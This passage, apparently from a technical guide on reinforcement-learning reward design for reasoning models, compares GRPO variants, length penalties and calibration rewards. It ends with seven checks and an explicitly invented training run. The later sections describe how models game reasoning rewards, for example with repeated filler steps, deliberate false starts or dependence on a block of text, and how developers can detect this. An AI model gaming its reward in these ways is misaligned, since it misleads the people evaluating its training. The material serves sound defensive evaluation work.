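LACONIC cut the average response of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 5,176 to 2,462 tokens over four mathematics benchmarks, while accuracy fell only from 51.1% to 50.3%. L1-Max used slightly fewer tokens but reached only 45.4% accuracy. The LACONIC paper also proves that an idealised version of its method comes within B/L_max of the best possible accuracy. With the limits used in training, this bound allows a loss of about 50 percentage points, so the experiments are much better evidence than the proof that the method preserves accuracy.

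The constraint can also apply to accuracy instead of length. *Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization* (2025) shortens reasoning as long as performance stays above a threshold. This suits a designer who knows how much accuracy a product needs but has no length in mind.

### Separate updates

A designer can also keep both rewards and apply them to different tokens. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) have the model solve a problem and then state its confidence. Their method, DCPO, updates the solution tokens with the outcome reward and uses a calibration reward only on the confidence tokens. The calibration reward compares the stated confidence with both the rollout's own result and the success rate across the group of rollouts for the same problem. If six of eight rollouts are right, the success rate is 0.75, which is a steadier target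 than a single rollout's 1 or 0.

On five mathematics benchmarks, Qwen3-8B trained this way matched GRPO's accuracy and beat RLCR, which puts both goals into one reward, by 4.3%. Its calibration error fell from 0.435 before training to 0.128 after.

The DCPO team explains RLCR's lower accuracy with a proof that accuracy and calibration conflict when a model is overconfident. Lowering confidence makes confident responses rarer, and those are more often right. However, the proof treats the success rate as a fixed target. An overconfident model can also become better calibrated by becoming more accurate, which serves both goals. RLCR's reward is highest when the model is both accurate and calibrated, so any conflict concerns how training reaches that point.

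*ADaPT* similarly applies its reward for choosing slow reasoning only to the token that opens the reasoning, because applying a preference for quick answers to the whole response would penalise long but correct work. *Monitorability Is Trainable* also splits its prediction score and its limit on behavioural change between the trace and the output.

Applying each reward to separate tokens works well for confidence, because confidence has its own tokens. It can't resolve a conflict between correctness and brevity, because both rewards have to act on the reasoning trace. The same weights also produce all the tokens, so an update to one part can still change the other.

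### Why a small weight can have a large effect

Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, even small length penalties can produce large advantages. Suppose four rollouts all give the right answer and earn a reward of 1, minus length penalties of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04. The rewards are then 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.96, with a standard deviation of about 0.011, so the advantages are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34.

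When the outcome reward no longer varies within a group, the length penalty determines the whole update. Making every penalty ten times smaller leaves the advantages almost unchanged, because the standard deviation they are divided by also becomes ten times smaller. The only difference comes from the tiny constant that implementations add to the denominator.

If the fourth answer is wrong, the original penalties give advantages of +0.60, +0.58, +0.55 and −1.73. The gap between the first and third rollouts shrinks from 1.79 to about 0.05, although their rewards haven't changed. A penalty can thus have almost no effect on hard prompts but determine the advantages on easy ones. If the model solves a prompt 90% of the time, all the answers are right in about 66% of groups of four, and that share grows as the model improves.

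Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, give a formula for the weight that a term really gets:

effective weight = λ · σ_c / σ_total

where σ_c is the standard deviation of the cost within the group and σ_total is that of the combined reward. When all the answers are right, σ_total is just λσ_c, so the effective weight is 1 whatever the value of λ. The team saw a similar problem in a small simulation where an agent crosses a grid while avoiding lava. The multipliers stayed small, but the effective weights were larger and very noisy. The agent almost never stepped on lava, although the constraint allowed it to do so 1% of the time.

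This also affects LACONIC, because it normalises the combined reward. In a group of correct answers where some exceed the budget, lowering λ from 1 to 0.1 changes almost nothing, and the penalty disappears only when λ reaches zero.

### Changing the normalisation

The most direct remedy is to stop dividing by the standard deviation. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this in Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"). Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO) instead normalises each reward separately, adds the results after multiplying each by its weight, and then normalises the sums across the whole batch. The table shows what happens to the four right answers when the designer cuts the length penalty to a tenth. For GDPO, this means cutting the penalty's weight from 1 to 0.1, and the table leaves out the final normalisation across the batch.

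| Method | Original advantages | After the cut |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | +1.34, +0.45, −0.45, −1.34 | Almost the same |
| Dr. GRPO | +0.015, +0.005, −0.005, −0.015 | +0.0015, +0.0005, −0.0005, −0.0015 |
| GDPO | +1.34, +0.45, −0.45, −1.34 | +0.13, +0.04, −0.04, −0.13 |

With GDPO, the designer has to apply the weight after normalisation, because dividing by the standard deviation would undo any scaling of the raw penalties.

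Liu, Chen and colleagues designed Dr. GRPO for a single outcome reward. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, lists two biases in GRPO that Dr. GRPO corrects. One is the extra weight that GRPO gives to prompts the model almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong.

Dr. GRPO also removes GRPO's division by response length. With that division, a wrong answer with an advantage of −1 gets −0.01 per token if it has 100 tokens but only −0.001 if it has 1,000, so a model can reduce the penalty per token by writing a longer response. For right answers, the division favours short responses. A length reward in ordinary GRPO therefore adds to an existing length preference.

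In tests on Qwen2.5-1.5B, Dr. GRPO made wrong answers much shorter and kept accuracy about the same. It also stopped responses from getting longer after the reward had levelled off. The team concludes that some of the increase in the length of R1-Zero's reasoning may have come from GRPO's length bias rather than better reasoning.

Removing the standard deviation can make training worse when there are two rewards. *GDPO* tested this on a task where the model had to call the right software tools and format the calls correctly, and averaged the results over five runs with Qwen2.5-1.5B.

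| Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

The paper attributes the 0% to unstable training. Another possible reason is that the correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1. GRPO amplifies small differences in format when the rollouts are equally correct, which may be how the model learned the format. The same amplification is harmful when the smaller reward term is a length penalty.

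GDPO also did better in mathematics. When only correct answers could earn the length reward, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 57.7% on AIME with GDPO and 53.3% with GRPO, compared with 55.4% for the starting model. With GDPO, 12.3% of responses exceeded the length limit, compared with 29.2% with GRPO. But when every response could earn the length reward, reducing its weight to 0.75 or 0.5 still had little effect under GDPO. Normalisation therefore isn't the only reason that changing a reward's weight can have little effect, because an easy reward can also dominate a hard one.

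Girgis and colleagues also normalise each term separately, but use adjustable multipliers. On GSM8K, they made shortness the main goal and treated correctness and valid formatting as constraints.

| Method, Qwen2.5-7B | Average tokens | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| GDPO | 127 | 76.8% |
| Constraints, normalised together | 120 | 73.1% |
| Constraints, normalised separately | 257 | 88.7% |

The third method used twice as many tokens, so some of its advantage may come from length. The comparison is easier for the 3-billion-parameter models, where GDPO got 77.0% right with 330 tokens and separately normalised constraints got 80.2% with 350.

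GDPO has three other weaknesses. It still adds the rewards, so a high score on one can outweigh a failure on another. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), a paper on training caregiving agents, gives the example of a response with a goal score of 8 and a safety violation, which could beat a safe response with a score of 5. GDPO can also amplify noise. If a judge gives four equally good traces 0.91, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.89, normalisation turns the first and last scores into advantages of +1.41 and −1.41. And if almost every group in a batch contains only right answers, the final normalisation across the batch makes a small length term large again.

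A designer can also discard groups in which every answer is right or every answer is wrong. DAPO, another variant of GRPO, drops groups whose rewards don't vary, which *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) calls silent groups. A length penalty makes rewards vary even when every answer is right, so the filter has to use correctness alone. This keeps the penalty from being the only source of reward differences within a group, but it also removes the easy prompts where shortening is safest. Li and colleagues' gated penalty instead applies only to those prompts.

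### Seven checks

Even a well-combined reward can produce traces that only look better, so a developer can run the following checks in order. The first two and the sixth need separate training runs or new test questions, so it helps to plan them before training starts.

1. Train a control on the outcome reward alone, with the same starting model, data and total compute. As Pan and colleagues note, the algorithm, the data and the sampling all affect the result, so a comparison with the starting model can't isolate the reward. LACONIC shows how much this matters. It shortened responses by 52% compared with the starting model but by only 29% compared with ordinary GRPO, and it was 1.9 points more accurate than GRPO instead of 0.8 points less accurate than the starting model. The developer should also repeat each run with several random seeds. *Why2Speak* (2026) found more variation between three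 runs with the same accuracy reward than between different rewards. *Stop if the reasoning improves no more than it does in the control, allowing for the variation between seeds.*

2. Measure accuracy on tasks that training didn't use, and decide beforehand how large a loss is acceptable. If the two models write responses of different lengths, compare them at similar lengths too. *When Rewards Disagree* (2026) tuned its baseline to finish within a few percent of the main method's length, so that only accuracy differed. *Stop if accuracy falls below the control by more than the agreed amount.* High accuracy is no reason to skip the other checks, since *RFEval* (2026) found it neither necessary nor sufficient for faithful reasoning.

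3. Track a measure of reasoning that training doesn't reward. For a CIR reward, this could be SR. The two usually rose together for Yu and colleagues, so a decline would be a warning. *Stop if the rewarded score rises while the unrewarded one falls below the control.*

4. Score the traces with a judge from a different model family. Test both judges first on traces with known faults. *RFEval* applied an existing reward for reasoning steps to DeepSeek-R1 models and found that it scored traces slightly higher when the reasoning and the answer disagreed. *Stop if the second judge finds no improvement.*

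5. Try the cheapest way to game the reward. Before training, take an honest trace, add the trick by hand, and compute the reward again. For a step score, the trick might be repeating a step. For CIR, it might be a deliberate false start, and for mutual information an early announcement of the answer. SR needs the stricter version that removes restatements of the question. *Stop if the trick raises the reward, or if it becomes more common during training.* *Why2Speak* gives an example that is easy to miss. Its faithfulness reward measured how much the model's behaviour changed when someone disturbed the reasoning, but a model can raise that score by depending on the presence of a block of text, whatever the text says. Replacing the reasoning with filler of the same length would expose this.

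6. Train another copy of the model to answer without reasoning. *Stop if it is as accurate as the model with the trace.*

7. Look at the worst traces as well as the average. Sample several traces per question, record the lowest score, and read some of the lowest-scoring traces. *Stop if the worst scores fall below the control's, even if the average rises.* If a monitor will rely on the traces, also run a hint test and measure CoT controllability.

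### An invented run

Suppose a company is training a small model to explain mathematics to students. It uses ordinary GRPO, and its reward is the outcome reward plus a judge's score averaged over the steps of the trace. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Measure | Before | Control, step 100 | Control, step 300 | Added reward, step 100 | Added reward, step 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
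| Accuracy on new tasks | 52% | 58% | 61% | 57% | 61% |
| Judge's score (rewarded) | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| Second judge's score | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| CIR (not rewarded) | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| Worst of four traces, second judge | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| Steps that repeat earlier text | 6% | 6% | 7% | 9% | 31% |

Three control runs with different seeds differ by at most 0.02 in CIR, and a model trained to answer directly gets 45% right.

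By step 300, CIR has dropped well below the control's, the worst traces have become worse, and nearly a third of the reasoning steps repeat earlier text. The company should have stopped the run when CIR first fell below the control's. Someone who watched only accuracy and the rewarded score would miss these problems and release the model, because it is as accurate as the control and its judge's score has risen by 0.26 since the start. The trace also still seems to help, since the direct model is 16 points less accurate.

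The model may be repeating steps because harmless filler raises the average step score. The repetition may also explain the drop in CIR, which falls when a model keeps writing after it has reached the answer. To find out, the company can delete the repeated steps and measure CIR again. If CIR returns to about 0.33, the useful reasoning is still there. If it stays near 0.22, the model has probably come to rely less on what it writes.

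Lowering the weight of the judge's score may not help much. On a prompt that the model solves 95% of the time, about two thirds of groups of eight contain only right answers, and GRPO cancels the weight in those groups. Giving the bonus only for right answers wouldn't help there either. The company should first fix the score, for example by removing repeated steps before averaging, and then normalise the two rewards separately so that the weight has an effect.

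The model from step 100 is more promising. It is a point less accurate than the control at that step but does better on the second judge's score, CIR and the worst traces. However, the company picked this checkpoint after seeing the results, so it probably looks better than it is. Before using it, the company should repeat the run with new seeds, stop at step 100 again, and test the models on questions that weren't used to choose the checkpoint.
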